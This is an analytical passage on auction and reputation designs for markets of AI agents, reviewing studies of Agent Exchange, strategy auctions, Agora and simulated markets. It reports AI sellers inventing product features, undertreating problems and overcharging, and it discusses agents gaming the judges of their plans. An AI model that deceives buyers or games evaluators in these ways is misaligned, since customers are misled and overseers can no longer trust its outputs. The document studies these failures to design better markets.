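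Zhao, Ramchurn and Jennings (2015), in *Efficient Task Collaboration with Execution Uncertainty*, study mechanisms that pay according to verified results and pool everyone's opinions. They prove that truthful reporting is achievable if and only if the pooling is multilinear, meaning that the estimate changes linearly with each report when the others stay fixed. A weighted average meets this condition, but taking the median or discarding reports far from the rest, both common defenses against fake ratings, does not. A market can still give less weight to reviewers who share a source of funds, because those weights don't depend on what the reviewers say.

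### Setting a discount for overconfidence

A buyer may not want to ignore a seller's claims entirely, because the seller could know something about the particular job. She can instead correct them for past overconfidence. One simple discount is

n/(n + k) × (average claim − actual success rate),

where n is the number of past jobs and k is the number after which the buyer applies half of the observed gap. A small k corrects overconfidence quickly but also punishes bad luck.

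Suppose k is 20 and B claims 95% every time. After three successes in five jobs, the discount is 7 percentage points. With its claim corrected to 88%, B has a surplus of $47.80 and still beats A. After 12 successes in 20 jobs, the discount is 17.5 points, B's surplus is $41.50, and A wins. B then gets no more jobs, so it can't show that it has improved unless the buyer gives it an occasional test job.

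A seller could also exploit the discount by understating its chances on small jobs and exaggerating them on a large one. Weighting past jobs by their value would make this less profitable. Making payment depend on success also discourages it, because a seller that deliberately wins a job it can't do will lose money on it.

### When a bad reputation helps the bidder who has it

A record can do harm if rival bidders see it but it has no effect on who wins. *Second-Chance Offers and Buyer Reputation* (Engelmann, Frank and colleagues, 2020) studies auctions in which one bidder is known to default sometimes. The highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. If the winner defaults, the seller makes the runner-up a second-chance offer to buy the object at the runner-up's own bid.

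Without defaults, every bidder should bid what the object is worth to him. The second-chance offer gives reliable bidders a reason to bid less, because a low bid saves them money if the winner defaults. The unreliable bidder then also pays less whenever he wins and completes the purchase, so he benefits from having his bad reputation publicized. The seller's revenue may be higher or lower than without a reputation system. Even so, the seller gains nothing by excluding him, because his bid still pushes up the price others pay.

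Engelmann and colleagues tested these predictions in laboratory experiments in which each participant took part in 100 auctions. Reliable bidders did bid less, but not by as much as the theory predicts. They responded mostly to a high risk of default and largely ignored a modest one. A system that draws attention to the worst defaulters may therefore cost sellers more than a low background risk that bidders mostly ignore.

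The same thing could happen when builders compete for a job. Suppose a reliable builder with costs of $1,000 faces a rival known to abandon half his jobs. If the replacement receives whatever he asked for, the reliable builder has a reason to ask for $1,200. He will earn $200 whenever the rival wins and drops out, although he will sometimes lose a job he could have won outright. The rival also benefits if the buyer pays the winner the next-lowest price, which has risen to $1,200. Markets for AI agents could easily have this problem, because handing a failed task to another agent takes little time or money. MarketBench's live market reassigned the task after every failed first attempt.

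The remedy is to let a bidder's record affect who wins, as a scoring auction does. Excluding the worst bidders may also make sense in procurement, where Engelmann and colleagues note that the cost of dealing with a default may be high enough to justify it. They ignore that cost in their own analysis because it is low in online sales.

### Designs for AI agents

*Agent Exchange* (Yang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) and *Agora* (Zhou, Leonardis and Feng, 2026) also propose auctions for AI agents. These designs and the strategy auctions of Alazraki and colleagues differ in what an agent has to submit.

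| Design | What an agent submits | Priced bids | Payment rule | Tested gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Exchange | Price, expected quality, time and risk | Yes | Based on the second-best score | Slightly better quality than random choice, but not than other simple rules, in a simulation |
| Strategy auctions | A short plan | No | None | More accurate and cheaper than the largest agent |
| Agora | Its confidence | No | None | More accurate than the best single model, after correction |

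Agent Exchange comes closest to a market. Groups of agents bid for a user's task, and the exchange weighs several attributes of each offer. Yang and colleagues tested a simplified version in a simulation that assumed every agent reported honestly. The auction achieved an average quality of 0.934, compared with 0.938 for choosing the agent with the best success rate, 0.939 for choosing the cheapest capable agent, and 0.929 for choosing at random. Yang and colleagues describe the auction as the most robust method, but two simpler rules varied less in their results. The simulation was unlikely to reveal a large advantage, because nearly all the agents had success rates above 98% before adjustments and the model capped every agent's chance of success at 95%.

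In a strategy auction, each agent submits a plan. All the agents, including the plan's author, rate it from 0 to 5. The system combines these ratings with a statistical measure of how much information the plan contains, then subtracts a cost estimated from the agent's price per token and the plan's length. Cheaper agents that lose the first round can study past winning and losing plans and try again.

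Alazraki and colleagues tested this with four sizes of the Qwen3 model on 753 search and coding tasks, and used some of those tasks to set the weights.

| | Largest agent alone | Strategy auction | Reduction in price per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search tasks solved | 63.8% | 67.3% | 42% |
| Coding tasks solved | 58.4% | 61.1% | 25% |

The savings per task would be smaller if the chosen agents needed more tokens than the largest one. The agents also had no interests of their own. Agents run by separate operators would have a reason to rate their own plans highly and to keep them short so that the job looks cheap. The stored examples record which plans won the auction, so an agent could learn to write plans the judges favor without getting better at the work, although accuracy did rise slightly when the agents used the examples.

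Agora breaks a problem into steps and asks each model how confident it is about each step. It corrects these confidence estimates with a formula fitted to past results on similar tasks, subtracts a penalty for the model's known cost, and chooses the model with the highest score. When it can check which answers were right, it also adjusts the correction by multiplying the log-odds of success by one number and adding another. With a multiplier of 0.5 and nothing added, a stated confidence of 95% becomes 81%, and 70% becomes 60%.

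Zhou and colleagues ran the auction with and without the correction.

| Test | Best single model | Auction, uncorrected | Auction, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 89.5% | 90.0% | 93.3% |
| Academic questions | 68.1% | 67.5% | 71.9% |
| Scientific programming | 44.2% | 42.3% | 44.4% |
| Questions about scientific papers | 48.2% | 46.9% | 56.9% |
| Mathematics with pictures | 53.3% | 49.3% | 55.3% |

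On four of the five tests, an auction based on the models' own confidence did worse than using one model for everything. This supports the case for correcting bids with records, but the auction itself contributed less than the table suggests. Breaking the academic questions into steps had already raised the best model's score to 70.0%. The 71.9% score also relied on telling the system which of its earlier answers were correct, and without that it scored 70.7%. The mathematics competition had only 30 problems, so one more correct answer adds 3.3 points.

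None of these tests shows whether payments or penalties improve agents' work. Agent Exchange has prices, but its simulated agents always told the truth. The other two designs produced measured gains on real tasks, in tests where no agent earned or lost anything.

### When to assign work without an auction

Strategy auctions and Agora are close to central assignment, because one system controls every agent and decides which ones work. They differ from an ordinary router mainly in asking the agents for information before each task. Whether asking is worthwhile depends on how many resources it takes and how much the information improves the choice of agent.

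Suppose ten agents each read 10,000 tokens of code before bidding, at $12 per million tokens, so that the bids cost $1.20 in total. For a job worth $60, the auction pays for itself if it raises the chance of success by more than 2 percentage points, but for a job worth $2, it would have to add more than 60 points. Cheaper bids lower these thresholds. Alazraki and colleagues report that their entire auction accounted for less than 1% of computing costs on average, because a plan takes a few hundred tokens and a full attempt may take millions. Agora needs only one short question for each pair of agent and step, but the total cost can still be significant if there are many agents.

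Choosing among agents can improve results only slightly if one agent is best at everything, and Zhou and colleagues recommend using that agent directly. Their largest gain came from two models with different strengths. One was much better at finding the right figure in a paper, and the other was much better at reasoning about it. Even then, a buyer who noticed this could try a fixed rule that sends each kind of step to the better model. A fixed rule also works for easy tasks, which can go to a small agent. On the simplest tasks in Alazraki and colleagues' study, the smallest agent solved about 90% as many as the largest, at a seventh of the price per token. On the hardest, it solved only about a fifth as many, so the buyer has to be able to tell easy tasks from hard ones.

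Alazraki and colleagues compared their auction with three routers that see only the task description. None of the routers solved more tasks overall than the largest agent alone, and those that saved money were less accurate. This suggests that the agents' plans contained useful information that the task descriptions lacked. In MarketBench, by contrast, the difference between the router and the market was too small to distinguish from chance.

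Auctions take much more computation when the buyer has to assign many related tasks at once, because the number of possible combinations grows very quickly. Ramchurn and colleagues' program took up to a minute to assign 6 tasks among 50 agents and hours to assign 8 tasks among 70. Modern computers are faster, but the problem remains hard. Auctions also work poorly with few bidders, so Agent Exchange switches to direct assignment at standard prices when too few take part.

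An operator that owns all its agents can usually assign work based on their records, since it doesn't need to uncover hidden costs or discipline anyone. Priced bids are more useful when the agents belong to different operators, whose tools, costs and spare capacity the buyer can't see.

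## How AI sellers respond to lost reputation and liability in experiments

Records and penalties can change which AI agent wins a job. They could also improve the work in three ways. The model may react within the task, because the text it reads includes news of the loss. The operator may respond between jobs by rewriting the agent's instructions, retraining the model or replacing it. Or buyers may stop hiring the agent, which raises the average quality of work even if the agent never changes.

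Four studies of simulated markets bear on these possibilities. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026; not the group that designed Agent Exchange), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, had AI models write product listings and lowered the models' ratings when buyers complained. Erlei and Meub repeated Dulleck and colleagues' credence-goods experiment with AI models as buyers and sellers. Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar (2026), in *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs*, simulated a labor market in which agents bid for work and earn ratings. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, studied how AI buyers choose among AI sellers.

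| Study | Reaction within the task | Change by the operator | Loss of business |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Tested | Only as a note added to the prompt | Follows from a formula |
| Erlei and Meub | Tested | Only as different goals in the prompt | Depends on AI buyers |
| Chiu and colleagues | Tested | Only as training that raises a skill score | Follows from a formula |
| Bansal and colleagues | Not tested | Not tested | Depends on AI buyers, who see no ratings |

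None of the four involves an operator with its own money at risk.

### A penalty based on complaints

Yang and colleagues built their market from real catalogs covering 793,678 products. Each AI merchant saw some of its product's true features and its rivals' listings, then wrote a listing. An added feature counted as invented if it appeared nowhere in the product's full record. Some merchants were told to list only features their product really had, but when the prompt also stressed competition, 63 to 80% of the features they added were still invented.

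However, these merchants had conflicting instructions. One version of the competitive prompt made beating rivals the merchant's only objective, and the other included the sentence "Ignore generic disclaimers." The result is good evidence that a strong sales instruction can override a request for honesty, but weaker evidence that models invent features whenever they have rivals. Five other wordings of the request did not solve the problem. The most effective was a warning that false claims lead to complaints and a penalty. Under one of the competitive prompts, it lowered the rate to 48% for GPT-4.1 mini and 43% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but Gemma 3 and Llama 3.3 stayed at 81% and 72%.

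A market usually can't check every claim, so the proposed penalty uses only complaints. A merchant's reputation r runs from 0 to 1, and the merchant sees it as a rating of up to five stars. It recovers a little each round and falls by

c(1 + λr) × max(0, D − τ).

D is the complaint rate, and τ is a tolerated rate, set somewhat above the rate at which satisfied buyers complain by mistake. The merchant is penalized only for the part of D above τ. The constant c sets the strength of the penalty, and the factor 1 + λr makes the penalty for the same excess larger for a highly rated merchant. Yang and colleagues use a τ of about 7.5% and a λ of about 3.6. With c set at 0.5 for illustration, the losses before any recovery are as follows.

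| Complaint rate | Five-star merchant loses | 2.5-star merchant loses |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Nothing | Nothing |
| 10% | 0.3 stars | 0.2 stars |
| 20% | 1.4 stars | 0.9 stars |

Highly rated merchants lose more because the model assumes that buyers examine their claims less closely and so complain less often when misled. A λ of 3.6 means that a misled buyer is 4.6 times as likely to complain about a merchant with the lowest possible rating as about one with the highest. A market could not verify this assumption from complaints alone. If buyers complain more about five-star merchants because they expected more from them, the formula penalizes those merchants too heavily.

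Honest merchants kept 100% of their sales under this penalty, compared with 91% under a flat penalty that counted every complaint and 96% under each of three standard reputation rules. Without the tolerance, they would have kept 89% under the new penalty.

The perfect score follows almost directly from setting the tolerance above the rate of mistaken complaints. Real merchants with few sales would have less protection. If 5% of satisfied buyers complain by mistake, an honest merchant with 20 sales has a 26% chance of getting at least two complaints, which exceeds the tolerance. An honest merchant with 1,000 sales would almost never exceed it.

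The tolerance is also harder to set for services, where honest work can fail. If careful agents fail on 20% of their jobs and each failure brings a complaint, the tolerance has to be above 20%. An agent that could keep its failures to 5% by working carefully could then skimp on many jobs without losing any of its rating.

Sellers could also try to exploit the tolerance. Yang and colleagues told models to invent as much as they could without exceeding it, but did not tell them the exact limit. The models misjudged the limit, invented 47 to 77% of their added features, and lost their ratings. A cheating seller that calculated the limit perfectly would have misled about 2% of buyers under the standard settings, and 12.5% if mistaken complaints were four times as common. The formula also gives complaints from rivals and customers the same weight, so a market would have to make sure that only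 real buyers can complain.

### Whether the penalty or the prompt changed the listings

Yang and colleagues compared four versions of the market over six rounds to find out why merchants changed their listings. They prompted these merchants to maximize long-run sales and told them that sales depended on their rating, which the merchants could see in every round. They did not instruct them to be honest.

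| Ratings fall after complaints | Note added to the prompt | Effect on the share of invented features |
|---|---|---|
| No | None | Starting point |
| No | Neutral advice to review the listing's wording and organization | Between 2 points lower and 4 points higher |
| Yes | The same neutral advice | About the same as without the penalty |
| Yes | A reminder that the rating fell after the merchant's own change, with advice to reverse it | 17 to 62 points lower |

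The penalty alone barely changed the merchants' behavior. Their ratings and sales fell, but they kept inventing features. Most of the improvement came with the reminder, which the program added only after a merchant's rating had fallen. In the version shown in the table, the reminder then stayed in the prompt for the remaining rounds. When the program removed it after one round, merchants went back to inventing features as soon as their ratings recovered.

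The reduction was 57 percentage points for Gemma 3 and 62 for Llama 3.3, the two models that invented the most, and 17 and 34 points for the other two. All four models were at least a year old when the study appeared in July 2026, and current models may need less help to connect a falling rating with their own false claims.

Yang and colleagues interpret the change as self-interested honesty rather than obedience. They note that the reminder never mentions honesty, and that explaining the link between false claims, complaints and sales in every round left the rate of invention near 50%, compared with 6 to 31% with the reminder. But the reminder includes the instruction "Reverse that specific change this round", while neither the explanation nor the neutral advice includes an instruction to remove anything. The merchants may simply have followed the instruction. Sending the same reminder to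 merchants whose ratings had not fallen could test this.

Whichever explanation is right, an operator could use the method with only a short program that tracks the agent's rating and adds a sentence to the prompt when the rating falls. The experiment is therefore better evidence that operators can make a penalty effective than that models respond to penalties without that help.

The method works only if the agent can identify the change that caused the fall. A merchant that added a false claim last week can remove it. A coding agent that lost its rating by accepting jobs that were too hard for it has no such change to reverse, and would need to know which jobs to refuse. The history cards in MarketBench gave models similar feedback about their past, which improved the average forecast but didn't help the models tell the jobs apart.

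### Liability among AI sellers

Erlei and Meub used GPT-5.1 for all four sellers and all four buyers in each market and kept the costs and payoffs of the human experiment. As before, only sellers knew whether a buyer had a small problem or a large one, which the cheap treatment would not solve. In 50 one-off markets for each set of rules, sellers without a stated goal behaved as follows.

| Rule | Buyers who hired a seller | What sellers intended to do |
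|---|---|---|
| None | None | Give the cheap treatment and charge for the expensive one |
| Verifiability (sellers charge for the treatment they give) | All | Give the cheap treatment, in most cases even when it was not enough |
| Liability (sellers must solve the problem) | All | Solve every problem, but overcharge |

Liability turned a market with no trade into one where everyone traded. But as in the human experiment, no seller could leave a problem unsolved, so we can't tell from this result whether the prospect of paying damages would make an AI seller more careful.

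Sellers also kept most of the gain. They charged about 8 points for either treatment, which left buyers with 2 points, compared with the 1.6 they could have had by not buying. The treatments cost sellers an average of 4 points, so they could earn about 4 points per customer.

### Reputation over sixteen rounds

Erlei and Meub also ran 15 markets of 16 rounds under each set of rules except liability. Reputation again meant only that buyers could recognize sellers they had dealt with before. The table compares people with GPT-5.1 sellers that had no stated goal, all in markets where sellers competed. Efficiency is the share of the possible gain from trade that the market achieved. The last column is calculated for markets in which exactly half of the problems are large.

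| Rules | Participants | Buyers who traded | Large problems given the cheap treatment | Reported efficiency | Efficiency with equal numbers of problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | People | 73% | 73% | 13% | |
| None | GPT-5.1 | 77% | 100% | 47% | 25% |
| Reputation | People | 85% | 64% | 14% | |
| Reputation | GPT-5.1 | 88% | 87% | 78% | 36% |
| Verifiability | People | 88% | 53% | 34% | |
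| Verifiability | GPT-5.1 | 99% | 100% | 9% | 31% |
| Both | People | 93% | 36% | 46% | |
| Both | GPT-5.1 | Over 99% | 99% | 50% | 32% |

Reputation and verifiability together halved the rate at which people undertreated large problems, but hardly changed GPT-5.1's rate. Reputation alone lowered GPT-5.1's rate somewhat, but overcharging of the customers it served rose from 62% to 100%. Among people, overcharging fell from 79% to 62%.

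The reported efficiencies of the AI markets are misleading. A small problem needs only a cheap treatment, so a market full of cheats looks efficient if most problems happen to be small. The reported earnings imply that about 73% of problems were small in the market with reputation, but only about 40% in the market with verifiability. With equal numbers of small and large problems, efficiency would have ranged only from 25% to 36% across the markets, so most of the apparent effect of the rules would disappear.

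The same correction changes the results for sellers instructed to maximize their own earnings. Their reported efficiency fell from 50% to 19% when buyers could recognize them, but with equal numbers of problems it would have risen slightly, from 21% to 25%, because more buyers traded. These sellers undertreated every large problem under both rules.

The efficiency figures for people and AI are also hard to compare, because human sellers without customers still received 1.6 points per round while AI sellers received nothing. The treatment rates don't depend on this difference.

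In theory, selfish sellers had little reason to care about reputation in this market, because everyone knew which round would be the last. People responded to reputation anyway. An AI market where nobody knows when trade will end might therefore produce better results than this one.

The goal in the seller's prompt mattered far more than any of these rules. Sellers told to care only about fairness, or only about the combined earnings of buyer and seller, undertreated at most 13% of large problems in any repeated market. An operator chooses this goal and could, in principle, change it in response to penalties.

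Whether an operator would want an honest seller depends on how honesty affects its earnings. Without verifiability, sellers that maximized combined earnings priced so low that they lost about a point per round. With verifiability, fair-minded sellers earned 0.85 to 1.15 points per round, slightly more than the 0.69 to 0.87 earned by sellers without a stated goal. But all four sellers in a market had the same goal, so the experiment didn't test whether a fair seller could survive among cheaper, dishonest ones.

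### Whether AI buyers punish bad work

The market can discipline bad sellers only if buyers leave them. Erlei and Meub found that AI buyers mostly looked at prices and ignored the incentives those prices gave sellers. In the one-off markets with verifiability, self-interested sellers charged on average 5 for the cheap treatment and 9 for the expensive one. Each price was 3 points above cost, so a seller had nothing to gain from giving the wrong treatment. Buyers could expect to gain 3 points by accepting, but none did.

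Sellers without a stated goal charged about 4 for the cheap treatment and 7 for the expensive one, which made the cheap treatment more profitable. A buyer who foresaw that sellers would therefore favor it would expect to gain only 1 point and stay away, but every buyer accepted. In the repeated markets, buyers kept returning to sellers they could recognize, even while losing money, as long as prices were low. Sellers with any customers typically had about three in the AI markets, compared with 1.5 in the human ones, so the cheapest seller took most of the business.

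Yang and colleagues found AI buyers similarly easy to mislead. They offered the buyers two listings for the same product, one honest and one with invented features. Gemma 3 chose the listing with a single invented feature 80% of the time, and the other three models chose false listings at least 95% of the time. The buyers couldn't check the claims, so it was reasonable to prefer a longer list of features, but their choices gave merchants a strong reason to lie.

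Bansal and colleagues designed a market where AI buyers could search for businesses, question them, receive offers and pay. The largest version had 100 customers and 300 businesses. Buyers strongly favored the first offer they received, which made a quick reply 10 to 30 times as valuable as better quality.

Buyers made worse decisions when they had more choice. When the number of search results rose from three to 100, customers' total benefit fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its lowest reasoning setting, and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many they found. When Bansal and colleagues instead gave each buyer the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result.

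That market had no ratings, so it doesn't show directly how AI buyers treat a bad record. But a strong preference for the first offer would weaken any rating system, since a badly rated agent could still win work by answering quickly. A market could hold all offers until a deadline and then show each buyer a short list that already takes sellers' records into account. A scoring auction goes further by including the record in the formula that picks the winner, so the outcome doesn't depend on the buyer noticing it.

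### Pay and concentration in a simulated job market

Chiu and colleagues used such a formula. In their simulation, agents either bid for jobs or spend a round training. The market scores each bid by

rating^0.6 / (price/budget)^0.4,

where the rating runs from 0 to 1 and the budget is what the client has announced it will pay. Apart from a small random element, the best score gets the job. Under this formula, an agent whose rating falls from four stars to three has to cut its price by 35% to remain equally competitive.

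The rating itself favors recent work. For each kind of job, the market adds up the quality an agent delivered, r, and the amount by which it fell short of perfect, s. Before adding each new result, it multiplies both totals by a factor λ. The rating is

(r + W × a)/(r + s + W),

where a is the average quality of recent work of that kind across the market and W is the weight given to this average. With a λ of 0.85, one of the values in the study, a bad result loses half its weight after four or five more results. An agent can therefore recover quickly, but a careless one also escapes its past quickly.

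Pay was higher when reputation counted for more. Agents using standard prompts bid an average of 91% of the client's budget when most of the weight was on reputation, compared with 67% when most of it was on price. Revealing the previous round's winning prices lowered later winning bids from 71% to 61% of the budget, because agents undercut one another.

The closest thing to liability in this simulation is a contract that reduces an agent's pay in proportion to any shortfall in quality. This contract raised average client benefit from 0.31 under a fixed fee to 0.66 on the study's scale, and benefit rose in every version of the market that Chiu and colleagues tried. Agents also trained more on average, but this effect was less consistent.

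Chiu and colleagues found that inequality among agents depended on how many kinds of work there were. Their 100 agents acted at random, so the results reflect the market's rules and not any model's strategy. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone gets the same and close to 1 if one agent gets nearly everything, was 0.70 with one kind of job and 0.24 with 64. Separate ratings for each kind of work let more agents find a specialty. Inequality was higher when each agent could take many jobs at once, because agents with the best ratings could accept all the work they were offered.

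The rating formula favors newcomers by starting them at the market average. Any agent with a below-average rating would therefore gain by starting again under a new name. But each simulation had a fixed set of agents, so the simulations did not test how the formula would affect entry or how many agents would abandon a bad record.

The simulation also builds in some of the improvement that a penalty is supposed to cause. In the standard version, an agent that bids and wins nothing automatically receives training in its first-choice type of work. A real agent that loses a bid gains no skill unless its operator intervenes.

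Chiu and colleagues found that prompting an agent to compare its rating with its real competitiveness raised its average market share from 10% to 15%. In the main experiments, however, an agent's ability was a number that the simulation assigned and used to generate results. An agent could estimate this number from its ratings without being able to judge whether it can fix a particular bug.

### Responses that a prompt cannot reproduce

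An AI seller in these experiments tries to earn money only because it is prompted to. One sentence in the prompt moved GPT-5.1 from undertreating nearly every large problem to undertreating very few. How strongly a seller responds to a penalty therefore depends on how the researchers word the prompt, and operators may word theirs quite differently. Erlei and Meub's prompt also asked the model to act as a participant in an experiment, and the model may behave differently when it handles real orders.

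Running a simulation many times doesn't solve this problem. Fifty markets of GPT-5.1 agents show precisely how one model responds to one prompt, but they don't represent fifty independent firms. Another model, or the next version of the same one, might respond differently.

Unlike these sellers, real operators can also retrain, withdraw or rename an agent, dispute the complaint, or go bankrupt. The effect of a penalty will depend largely on which of these is cheapest.

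Most of the sellers' mistakes were also unsuitable for testing a remedy for overconfidence. Erlei and Meub gave every seller a perfect diagnosis, and the merchants in Yang and colleagues' study could have stayed honest by listing only the features they were shown. Both studies mainly test how sellers behave when they can do the right thing but have a reason not to. The contract experiment by Barkan and colleagues comes closer to testing overconfidence, because its models could try and still fail at actual programming tasks, but their losses were only numbers in a prompt.

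Markets with real jobs could provide better evidence. Chiu and colleagues describe several sites that appeared in early 2026, including ClawGig, ClawTasks and WORQ, where AI agents find work through listings, proposals or bounties. They note that new agents can join cheaply, checks are limited and rating systems are still basic. They don't cover how agents or operators react to bad ratings.

A site like this could randomly assign agents to different penalties, such as escrow alone or escrow with a stake. It could then record whether an unchanged agent bids differently after a failure, whether its operator modifies or renames it, and how much work it still gets. To measure the response to honest misjudgment, it would also need to ask each agent to estimate its chance of success before every job.
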